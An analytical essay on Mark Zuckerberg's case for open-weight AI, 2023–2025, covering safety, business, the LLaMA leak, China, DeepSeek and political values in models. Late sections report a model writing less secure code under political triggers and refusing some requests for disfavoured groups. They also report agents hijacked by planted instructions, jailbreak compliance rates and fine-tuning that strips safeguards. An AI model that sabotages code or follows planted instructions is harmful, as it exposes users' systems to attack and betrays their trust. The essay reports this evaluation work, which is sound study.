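# Mark Zuckerberg's case for open-weight AI, from safety and innovation to competition with China (2023–2026)

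## The 2023 case: openness for safety and innovation

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued since 2023 that developers of powerful AI models should let anyone download them, and Meta has released several generations of its own language models this way. At first he argued mainly that openness would improve safety and innovation, and he acknowledged that Meta would benefit too. He later added competition between the United States and China to his case.

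A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn its input into text. The developer sets these weights through training, which means feeding the model text and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking the developer. They can also change its behaviour by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

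Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights, such as those of OpenAI's GPT-4, stay on machines the developer controls, and customers use the model through the developer's products or a paid interface. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or replace the model overnight.

Zuckerberg usually calls open-weight models "open source AI". The phrase comes from software, where source code is the human-readable text of a program and an open source licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Most open-weight releases don't meet that standard, because the developer withholds the training data and often attaches conditions. Goldman reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024) that in October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, accused Meta of "polluting" it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president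 of global affairs, replied that nobody owns the words "open source". The name matters more than Clegg allowed, because part of Zuckerberg's 2023 argument relies on the record of open source software, and so depends on how closely a model resembles a program.

### LLaMA, the leak and Llama 2

Zuckerberg (2023) announced LLaMA, Meta's new language model, in a Facebook post on 24 February. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta offered no commercial licence. Meta had reason to be careful. In November 2022 it had released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, and withdrawn it after three days of criticism because it invented research papers and gave dangerous advice.

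The restriction on LLaMA failed within days, when the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests could not contain it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Zuckerberg dated 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley accused Meta of releasing the model without any meaningful risk assessment and said that it should have foreseen the spread. They also asked what safeguards Meta had used and whether it had considered other ways of working with researchers. The letter alarmed supporters of open models, and experts told VentureBeat that it was a threat to open-source AI as Congress was turning to regulation.

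The leak prompted developers to write to Zuckerberg and his colleagues asking for an open release, and Meta's leaders began to hold weekly calls on what to do with the next model. According to Goldman, Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, the head of AI research, wanted to release it widely. They expected outside work to improve the model faster and at lower cost, which would help Meta because it was lagging behind its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if somebody used the model for hacking. After hearing all sides, Zuckerberg decided to release it.

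Zuckerberg (2023) made the decision public on 18 July in a Facebook post announcing Llama 2. This time businesses could also use the model for free. However, Meta did not release the training data, barred uses such as crime and warfare, and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, interpreted the licence requirement as a way to shut out competitors. David Evan Harris, a former Meta research manager, told GZERO Media in *Why Meta opened up* that only the threat of a lawsuit backed the rules. That threat might deter Google but probably not a criminal.

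### Zuckerberg's reasons

Zuckerberg gave his reasons at length on episode 383 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg* (Fridman, 2023), published on 8 June, two days after the senators' letter. He would not yet say whether Llama 2 would be open.

Zuckerberg began with recruitment. He said many of the best researchers want to share their work, and Meta offers them that freedom and industrial-scale computing. When he approached LeCun in 2013, for example, LeCun first asked whether Facebook would open-source its research. But this is mainly a reason to publish research. It only modestly supports releasing the weights of a company's best model, because papers and smaller models might satisfy most of the same researchers.

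Zuckerberg also wanted people outside a few large companies to be able to build with advanced AI. He said that training a leading model took hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure, and that students, hackers and startups would invent things with such models that Meta could learn from. Later, when Fridman asked whether building a superintelligence might corrupt him, Zuckerberg said the world would not be best served by a small number of organisations holding the technology.

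The argument about power is harder to support than the argument about innovation. Useful inventions require only that many people have a good model, and LLaMA was good enough. To balance the power of the leading companies, outsiders would need models about as strong as the leaders' own, which LLaMA was not. They would also depend on Meta for the next model, because downloading the weights lets people use a model but doesn't give them the means to train its successor.

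Zuckerberg was candid about the benefit to Meta. He cited llama.cpp, a program that outside developers wrote to run LLaMA efficiently on small computers such as laptops. He said their work let Meta run its own copies with far less computing power, though he gave no figure. He compared this with the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server designs so that wider use would make them cheaper and better. Harris criticized the same effect as getting people "to do free labor for Meta".

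This reason had the firmest evidence of any in 2023, because the saving had already happened. It also helps explain what Meta kept closed. Zuckerberg said the company did not publish the core code of WhatsApp or Instagram, because it was not general enough for others to use. Another, plainer explanation is that Meta earns most of its money from advertising in its apps, so it could give away a model, which is an input to that business, without giving away the business itself.

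Zuckerberg's largest claim was about security. He said open source software tends to be more secure because more people examine it and find the holes, whereas closed developers rely on outsiders not knowing how a system works. He extended this argument to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. He thought openness made good alignment more likely at the scale AI had reached by then. People outside Meta were already trying different fine-tuning recipes on LLaMA, and Meta could adopt the best. He liked LeCun's idea of a Wikipedia-style community that would fine-tune models together, but admitted he had not worked out how to run one. In his July post on Llama 2, which IndustryWeek quoted, he repeated that openness improves safety because more people can "identify and fix potential issues".

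### Do many eyes make a model safer?

The many-eyes argument describes how programmers repair open software. Someone reads the code, finds the faulty lines and proposes a fix. The maintainers publish a new version, and users install it.

People can't find faults in a model's weights by reading them, as they can with source code. The largest LLaMA model consisted of 65 billion numbers, and no single line among them caused it to write scam letters when asked. Outsiders can find faults by testing the model's answers and reduce them by fine-tuning, but the next person can fine-tune the faults back in. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, quoted by GZERO Media, listed "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the security risks of publishing weights.

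Getting the correction installed is even harder. The owner of a web server installs a patch because the flaw exposes the owner to attack. With a language model, the person who benefits from a flaw is often the user, and a fraudster whose copy helps with fraud has no reason to replace it. The senators made a version of this objection, arguing that a developer can update a closed model in response to abuse, while released weights remain available to bad actors permanently. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* raised it again over a later Llama model, doubting that Meta could build a kill switch for a model it no longer controlled.

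Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta aims to fight abuse on its social networks by making attacks so difficult that attackers go elsewhere. Meta can do this on services it runs, but it has no comparable way to deter misuse of an open-weight model copied to someone else's computer.

Defenders of open weights reasonably reply that researchers need the weights to study a model's flaws. With only the model's answers, they cannot examine how it produced them, or retrain it and observe what changes. The senators conceded much of this, writing that a full release permits kinds of research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not as readily allow. Outside use did expose faults in LLaMA. The senators reported in their letter that it would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, a request ChatGPT refused. They also reported that Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a chatbot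 built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers.

*Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quotes a company statement that makes the most defensible version of the argument, which is that Meta's teams can learn from how others use the models and improve them. Zuckerberg said much the same in June about the work on Llama 2. Scrutiny of one model can make its successor safer, but it does nothing for the copies already in circulation. It also doesn't settle who should get the weights. The senators asked about access through an interface or within a restricted environment on Meta's machines, and either would allow some of the research. Meta had tried a compromise with LLaMA by giving the weights only to approved researchers, but the leak suggests that such a restriction is hard to maintain.

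### The superintelligence condition

Zuckerberg limited his claim to the models of the time. He said nobody looked at LLaMA and thought it was anywhere near a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He also said Meta's models were about a tenth the size of the largest ones from OpenAI and Google, though he noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew the exact size of GPT-4. He thought the balance favoured openness at this stage. Something closer to superintelligence would need much more discussion, he said, and Meta had not decided what it would do in that case. He was "certainly not saying" that the same position would apply to everything Meta ever built.

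Fridman returned to the subject in the last half hour, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Zuckerberg said he had thought seriously about such warnings and expected new risks as systems advanced. For the time being, he worried more that people would neglect fraud, scams and other harms that were sure to come. He also distinguished intelligence from autonomy. A virus is simple but does great damage because it spreads by itself, whereas a very intelligent system might remain a tool. He thought policymakers should focus on autonomy.

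He did not apply this distinction to open weights, where it complicates his case. Anyone with the weights can connect the model to other software, give it a goal and leave it running. The developer then cannot control how much autonomy the model gets.

Zuckerberg ended more hopeful about openness than he had begun. He was "quite confident" that releasing current models did more good than harm. He also saw a good argument that this would stay true closer to superintelligence, but he had not made up his mind.

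Zuckerberg never promised in 2023 to release every model. If Meta later withheld one because it had become too dangerous, that would be consistent with what he told Fridman, which matters for interpreting his July 2025 statement on caution. The condition he gave Fridman did not cover withholding a model to protect revenue.

The condition was weak because it was vague. Zuckerberg named no capability that would trigger the further discussion, no test for it and nobody outside Meta who would take part. The senators had asked for something similar when they asked whether Meta had guidelines on when a model was too large or too capable to release. The comparison of sizes also soon lost its force. By July 2024, Goldman writes, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. In January 2024 Zuckerberg had already declared that Meta meant to build general intelligence,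 roughly human-level ability in every field, and "open source it responsibly". The word "responsibly" was almost all that remained of the condition in that announcement. Wendy Hall, a professor at Southampton who advises the UN on AI, called it irresponsible even to suggest open-sourcing such a system.

### OpenAI's opposite course

OpenAI, by contrast, was becoming less open. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed little about how it had built the model. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Vincent (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*) that the company's earlier openness had been wrong. He predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

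Yet, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out, Sutskever put competition first when he explained why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret. OpenAI, which was ahead, had more to lose by giving its model away than Meta did. Each company's safety argument suited its market position, which is a reason to examine both arguments closely but does not make either of them false.

### The September conversation and the absence of China

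Zuckerberg spoke with Fridman again in episode 398 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, published on 28 September (Fridman, 2023). He was glad to have released Llama 2, which had been downloaded more than he expected, and thought its value significantly outweighed its risks. He said Meta had reached that view after a rigorous assessment that included red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but he did not describe the findings. He was still deciding on each model separately, and though he hoped to release Llama 3 as well, he said it would need a similar debate and similar tests.

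Neither conversation contains an argument based on national competition. In June Zuckerberg named China once, as the country where Microsoft had run an early chatbot. He mentioned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, only as a company that had grown well, and Russia only in connection with networks of fake accounts. China did not come up in September. In the dispute over LLaMA, foreign states were a reason for caution. According to GZERO Media, Meta's lawyers had warned before the first release that regulators might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries using the model.

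## The 2024 letter: China enters the argument before DeepSeek

Zuckerberg did make a national argument to senators in 2023. He spoke on 13 September, two weeks before Fridman published their September conversation, at a closed-door AI forum hosted by Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) listed American leadership first among four considerations behind Meta's open releases. He said America should "define the technical standard that the world uses", and he preferred American companies to set it because they could work with the US government on important issues.

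In his remarks to senators, Zuckerberg named Abu Dhabi as a rival and said the next leading open source model would come from there. He said other countries were working on such models too, but didn't mention China. The national theme was clear enough that a trade site, Search Engine Journal, put it in a headline, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks To Senators Promotes American AI Dominance*. The idea of an American standard therefore predates DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, by about sixteen months.

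He also told the senators that Meta were not "zealots" about openness and would reconsider it if systems came close to superintelligence. That was a little firmer than his position in June, when he had promised Fridman only more discussion.

### The Patel interview

Zuckerberg returned to the risks in an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first two Llama 3 models. He said he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would withhold a model if its capabilities changed qualitatively in a way that made release irresponsible.

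Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg gave no example, and said the question was which bad behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can undo a mitigation by fine-tuning, and gave the example of a model that could explain why someone's smallpox sample had failed to grow. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he agreed that people acting in bad faith would try it. This creates a problem for his test, under which Meta should withhold a model whose dangers it cannot mitigate. If fine-tuning can remove the mitigations, the test rules out releasing any model with a seriously dangerous underlying ability.

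Zuckerberg answered that he worried more about an untrustworthy actor having a much stronger AI than everyone else, "whether it's an adversarial government or an untrustworthy company". He compared such an actor to a hacker who travels back a year or two with knowledge of security holes nobody has yet found. If good AI were widespread, he argued, defenders could harden their systems together, and an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often. Patel asked whether bioweapons work that way. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure everything did, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training.

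Patel was also the one who brought up China. He said one might not want to publish a model's architecture if China could use it to catch up and then win an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. He offered this as one of several reasons for keeping options open, and Zuckerberg said only "Yeah."

In the interview, Zuckerberg also set a commercial condition that he had not given Fridman. Asked whether he would release a model that cost $10 billion, he said he would as long as it was helping Meta. If outsiders found ways to run models 10% more cheaply, for example, Meta would save billions. But if the model became more of the product, releasing it would be a "trickier economic calculation". He didn't think Meta was in that position yet.

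### What the letter argued

Zuckerberg published his fullest case, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024. It accompanied Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Meta called the model the first open one at the frontier of AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), thought this was close to true but ranked the model behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

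The letter begins with Linux, the free operating system that once trailed closed versions of Unix and now dominates servers. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way. He told developers that open models would let them keep their data in-house, spend less and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the model or the terms. They could also fine-tune their own versions or use distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's outputs.

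Zuckerberg then explained what Meta would gain from releasing its models. Siegler (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*, was struck that he named Apple when complaining about its fees, its rules and the products it had blocked. Zuckerberg wanted to ensure that no competitor could restrict Meta's AI products in the same way. He expected so much competition that releasing any one model would give away little advantage. Meta's business also did not depend on selling access to models, so a release would not undercut its revenue as it would OpenAI's.

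In the last part of the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that openness would spread the benefits of AI around the world and keep a few companies from concentrating power. On accidental harms, he repeated the 2023 argument about outside scrutiny. TIME's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Intensified the Battle for AI’s Future* (2024) describes his newer argument about deliberate misuse, that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less.

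That might work against a criminal gang, but it offers no protection against a state with vast computing power of its own. Zuckerberg therefore had to address China separately in the letter, as an objection to openness.

### The stolen-weights argument

His answer takes up one paragraph, which has this structure:

1. America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies do little to make theft harder.
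2. If all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would therefore probably have the leading ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.
3. Closed development would also constrain American innovation, which makes it more likely that the US doesn't lead at all.
4. The US should therefore build an open ecosystem, have its leading companies work closely with the government and allies, and so keep a lasting first-mover advantage.

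The reference to a thumb drive is barely an exaggeration. At two bytes per weight, the 405B model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a large thumb drive.

But publishing the weights can still help an adversary that might have been able to steal them. Theft takes skill and time, and it can fail. A spy agency that succeeds also has reason to keep its copy secret. Once Meta publishes the weights, any Chinese company, university or police force can get them openly, along with the documentation. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free".

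According to Mowshowitz, Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train the 405B model. US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips, including the H100, to China. A Chinese laboratory that downloads the weights therefore gets a model it would struggle to train itself, though it still needs chips to use it. Mowshowitz expected people to use the model mainly to train other models, and he feared this would help America's rivals most. He thought the release did more good than harm, national security aside, but he called the claim that openness helps America against China "essentially gaslighting".

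Zuckerberg passed over a third option, better security. His first premise describes how companies behaved in 2024, which could change. That May, RAND had published a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on how to protect weights. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking them and five levels of security, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. A later RAND report partly supports Zuckerberg. It found that developers can centralise and secure weights, but that the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and are far harder to contain. Good security would therefore probably delay China rather than stop it.

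By Zuckerberg's own measure, though, a delay matters a great deal. That week he told Bloomberg that trying to lock everything down was "really wrong" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology*, 2024). He thought a lead of five or ten years was unrealistic, but a perpetual lead of six or eight months was a reasonable goal and "a very big advantage". Sun (2024) reports that he said even a few months can add up. If so, it is also useful to keep the best weights secure for a few months. Meta could release each model once it had a better one, and startups and universities would still get something useful, but Zuckerberg compared his open ecosystem only with a world in which every model is closed.

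His third premise holds up better because it doesn't depend on theft. American companies and universities might build so much on open models that the country gains more than it gives away, even though Chinese developers use the same weights. This position is coherent and fits his description of "decentralized and open innovation" as America's advantage, but he offered no evidence that Americans would benefit more than the Chinese. It is also hard to reconcile with his April interview with Patel, in which he valued open models for creating a "more even and balanced playing field". If published weights level the field, America's lead has to come from something else, such as chips, skilled people or the next model.

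### How commentators received it

Technology leaders including Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey praised the letter. Siegler thought Zuckerberg had deliberately criticized China by name when he could have written vaguely of "state actors", and read the passage as a warning to American regulators too. TIME called the letter "a deft political move", since lawmakers in California and Washington were considering bills that would limit which models a company could release openly. The argument that restrictions would help China was useful to Meta in that dispute, whatever its merits.

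Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected to the idea that large actors would keep small ones in check. He told TIME that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power, and that countries with weak institutions would suffer most from AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay on the same subject in late July and recommended keeping the most advanced AI from China. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, compared it with Zuckerberg's letter in the newsletter ChinaTalk and attributed part of the two men's disagreement to their companies' different businesses. He also observed that neither man discussed China's own AI industry, including its growing open-source community. Zuckerberg had written about China as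 a country that would take American models.

The old dispute over the term "open source" resumed. LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a notice on a news site for Linux developers, called Llama's claim to the label "debatable at best". The comparison with Linux is open to this objection because programmers can rebuild Linux from its source code but cannot rebuild Llama from its weights. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Case-in-Point*, accused Meta of trying to capture the term and noted that the draft EU AI Act exempted "open source" models. That exemption may have given Meta a reason beyond publicity to use the label.

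### Llama in Chinese military research

Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on 1 November that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned one of Meta's open-weight Llama models to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Meta prohibited military use of its models and called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised.

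ChatBIT was probably not very powerful. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* shows that ChatBIT's makers measured it against Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on the same Meta model, so its better scores are weak evidence of how it compared with the leading systems. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau of Meta dismissed its 100,000 military dialogue records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. But the researchers could make do with so little data because Meta had already done the expensive training.

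It is unclear which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Reuters named Llama 2 but gave the first LLaMA's release date, and the details in the Jamestown article fit that earlier model better. Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers before it leaked, so ChatBIT may partly illustrate Zuckerberg's point that weights get out.

Other groups clearly used Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used it to plan radar jamming in simulated air combat and reported scores about 25–31% higher. Such groups published their work in academic papers, which they would be very unlikely to have done with stolen weights. The stolen-weights argument leaves out this kind of wide, casual use, though none of it shows that Llama changed the military balance.

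Meta replied that a single outdated American model was "irrelevant", since Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, reports that Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, instead said the case showed the need for export controls on American AI.

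On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meyer doubted that this was a reaction to the story, because Meta was unlikely to have assembled so many partners in a few days. Until then, the licence's ban on military use had restrained law-abiding American contractors more than Chinese researchers. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, and Meta added more allies in 2025.

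The announcement also gave a new reason for openness, which was that other countries should build on American models instead of Chinese ones. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, predicted that a global open standard for AI would emerge, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part. He wanted American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". Zuckerberg had argued in July that closing American models would not keep them from China. Clegg's argument becomes more pressing as Chinese models improve.

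Clegg made this case more than two months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. After its release, The Japan Times (2025) wrote that Zuckerberg had long argued an American model was needed. His Senate remarks support this, although in the July letter he discussed Llama becoming the industry standard chiefly as a benefit to Meta.

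## After DeepSeek-R1: the argument for an American standard, January to April 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained its own base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. A further round of reinforcement learning aimed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

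DeepSeek had less computing power than Meta, yet its model competed with Llama. DeepSeek released the model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it with almost no conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that US and European technology stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in one day on the news that DeepSeek had apparently built its model cheaply. Wall Street nevertheless thought the news was good for Meta, which did not depend on selling access to models.

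DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1, some of which it made by training Llama models on R1's answers. Supporters of openness could cite these as outside improvements to Llama that cost Meta nothing. Critics could reply that Meta had given a Chinese competitor a popular American model through which to spread its own work. The distilled models do not show that DeepSeek used Llama to build R1 itself.

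### The January earnings call

Zuckerberg responded on 29 January, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked how Zuckerberg's views on open source were evolving and whether it could lower the cost of AI. Zuckerberg began with the commercial case he had made since 2023, comparing Llama to Meta's published server designs. As more people used Llama, he said, chipmakers and developer platforms would optimise their products for it, which would make it cheaper to run.

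Discussing DeepSeek, Zuckerberg said he expected one open source standard to emerge globally and that "for our kind of national advantage, it's important that it's an American standard". He added that the news had only strengthened Meta's conviction.

Zuckerberg had told senators much the same in September 2023, and Clegg had named China as the competitor in November 2024. By now, though, a Chinese model was a serious candidate to become the standard, and Zuckerberg was making the argument to investors. The argument also suited the new Trump administration, which he praised on the same call because it "prioritizes American technology winning".

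Later in the call Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked what it meant for Meta if DeepSeek and others used Llama to train models faster and more cheaply. Zuckerberg did not address the use of Llama. He said DeepSeek had done several novel things that Meta hoped to adopt, and that the industry worked this way "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not". If American and Chinese companies learn from each other's releases, an American standard gives the United States less of a technical lead than the term implies.

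### Power and chips

Zuckerberg gave a fuller account to Patel on 29 April, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. Patel asked whether China might win because it was better at building power supply and data centres. Zuckerberg agreed that China was bringing more power online, and said the US would be at a significant disadvantage unless it made power supply and data centres easier to build. This is a reason to change planning rules, but it adds nothing to the case for releasing weights because it applies equally to companies that keep their models closed.

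He also thought export controls were "clearly working in a way". Nvidia could sell only weakened chips in China, so DeepSeek's engineers had to spend their time on low-level optimisation, rewriting the code that moves data through the chips. American labs had not needed to do this. In his view, that was why DeepSeek's model handled only text when every new major model also handled images and voice. (DeepSeek had published small, separate image models, but its flagship models were text-only.)

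The first half of this explanation is plausible, since a lab short of good chips has good reason to use them efficiently. The second half is a guess about DeepSeek's priorities, and Zuckerberg gave no evidence for it. His account also strengthens the objection to his 2024 release, that published weights help Chinese labs get around a chip shortage. Another effect of the controls was that DeepSeek published its advances, which Meta planned to use. Zuckerberg had told investors about this in January but didn't mention it to Patel.

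### Would one standard lock developers in?

Patel then questioned the idea of an American standard, asking why it would matter which model people built on first. Apple's App Store is hard to leave because so much depends on it, he said, but someone who had built software around DeepSeek could easily switch it to Llama 4. He also noted that the models kept changing. Llama 4 had a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, and Llama 3 did not.

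Suppose a firm has built a tool that uses R1 to draft replies to customers' emails. The tool sends the model each email with some instructions. To switch to Llama 4, the firm downloads it, loads it into its serving software and connects the tool to it. The firm then runs a few hundred old emails through the tool, looks for answers that got worse and rewrites the instructions. This might take days or weeks. By contrast, a developer who wants to leave the iPhone has to rewrite the app and persuade customers to buy a different phone.

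Switching from R1 to Llama would be more expensive if the firm has fine-tuned R1, because those changes fit only R1's weights. The firm still has its training examples, though, so it can fine-tune Llama on them and pay again only for computing and testing. A bank or hospital might also need to repeat a long safety review.

Zuckerberg had described the strongest source of lock-in to investors. If chipmakers and software companies optimise for one family of models, the others become slower and more expensive to run, so more developers choose the optimised family. But Patel's point about design also applies here, because chips tuned closely to Llama 3 might have needed retuning for Llama 4.

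*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes another mechanism. It argues that as open models spread through Chinese factories, robots and laboratories, they may generate specialised data that American companies cannot easily replicate. That could give China a lasting lead in those industries. It would not trap a developer in Brazil who runs DeepSeek on her own computers, and running it that way sends no data back to China.

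Zuckerberg used none of these arguments. He first asked what Patel meant by "contingent". When Patel explained, Zuckerberg replied that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world", and moved on to security. Values and security are reasons to care which model people use today, but they do not explain why an early lead would last. Without lock-in, the contest is less urgent, because users can replace a Chinese model if they discover a problem with it, though this does not protect them from problems they never discover.

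### Do models carry national values?

Zuckerberg offered an anecdote as evidence. Meta had translated an early version of Llama into what he thought was French, but French people told the company it sounded like an American who had learned the language. He said Meta had also found certain values in Chinese models, and that changing those values took more than "a light fine-tune".

Later studies support the claim that Chinese models carry such values. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The absolute rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model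 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

CAISI is not a neutral party, since the Commerce Secretary announced its results as proof that "American AI dominates". But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1's answers differed more from those of a mostly Western group of models than the Western models' answers differed from one another. On 100 questions about American politics, R1 showed no significant difference. The method measures how far answers are from those of Western models, so it cannot show which answers are true.

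The effect also depends on how people use the model. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In the *Auditing* study, the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not diverge on Chinese subjects. The cause is unclear, but that result makes it harder to assume that anything built on R1 will have those values.

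### Could a model hide vulnerabilities in code?

Zuckerberg's more serious worry was that a model with ties to another government might write vulnerabilities into code for that government's intelligence agencies to exploit. A company that used such a model to secure its systems might later discover that everything was open to attack.

The closest test so far is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave R1 fifty coding tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the kind of organisation the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the results. On a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

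CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the request contained no such detail. The code was also significantly less secure when requests mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer.

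The Tibet figure needs some caution. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the increase amounts to about 20 more vulnerable answers, and the worst of 121 variations will look bad partly by chance. The clustering of triggers around subjects Beijing censors is stronger evidence. Lawfare also pointed out that CrowdStrike did not publish figures for how the other models responded to the same triggers.

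CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably had not trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. A model that has learned to treat "Uyghurs" as a negative word may do worse work for Uyghurs. Political training can therefore plausibly worsen the code a model writes, which supports part of Zuckerberg's concern, but nobody has shown the deliberate sabotage he described. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that there has never been solid evidence for officials' fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

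DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so CrowdStrike could run the test on its own machines and read the model's reasoning. Zuckerberg's 2023 argument about outside scrutiny applies to a Chinese open model as much as to Llama.

CAISI found a different weakness. It tested whether agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, could be hijacked by malicious instructions planted in a simulated environment. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as the leading American models. A common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, made the same DeepSeek model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Any criminal can exploit such weaknesses, so they are a reason to avoid those DeepSeek models whatever one thinks of China. The weaknesses may be temporary, though.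 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that newer Chinese model.

### Which distillation is safe?

Zuckerberg was open to developers making some use of Chinese models. He was enthusiastic about distillation, which he said could keep 90–95% of a large model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. Developers could also combine the strengths of several models, for example by taking coding ability from one and image handling from another.

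He thought that distilling general language ability was "quite fraught", because the source model's values would come with it. He considered reasoning safer to distil if developers kept to subjects with answers they could check, such as mathematics and code. He said they should then filter the code for security problems and have experts test the finished model for unwanted behaviour. He was "pretty confident" in this approach and said Meta had researched it, but he gave no results.

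The evidence since then is mixed. CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found the same problem with trigger words, often in a more extreme form, so the American base model did not prevent it. Zuckerberg considered code one of the checkable subjects, but a program can pass every functional test and still be insecure, so catching those flaws would depend mostly on his security filters.

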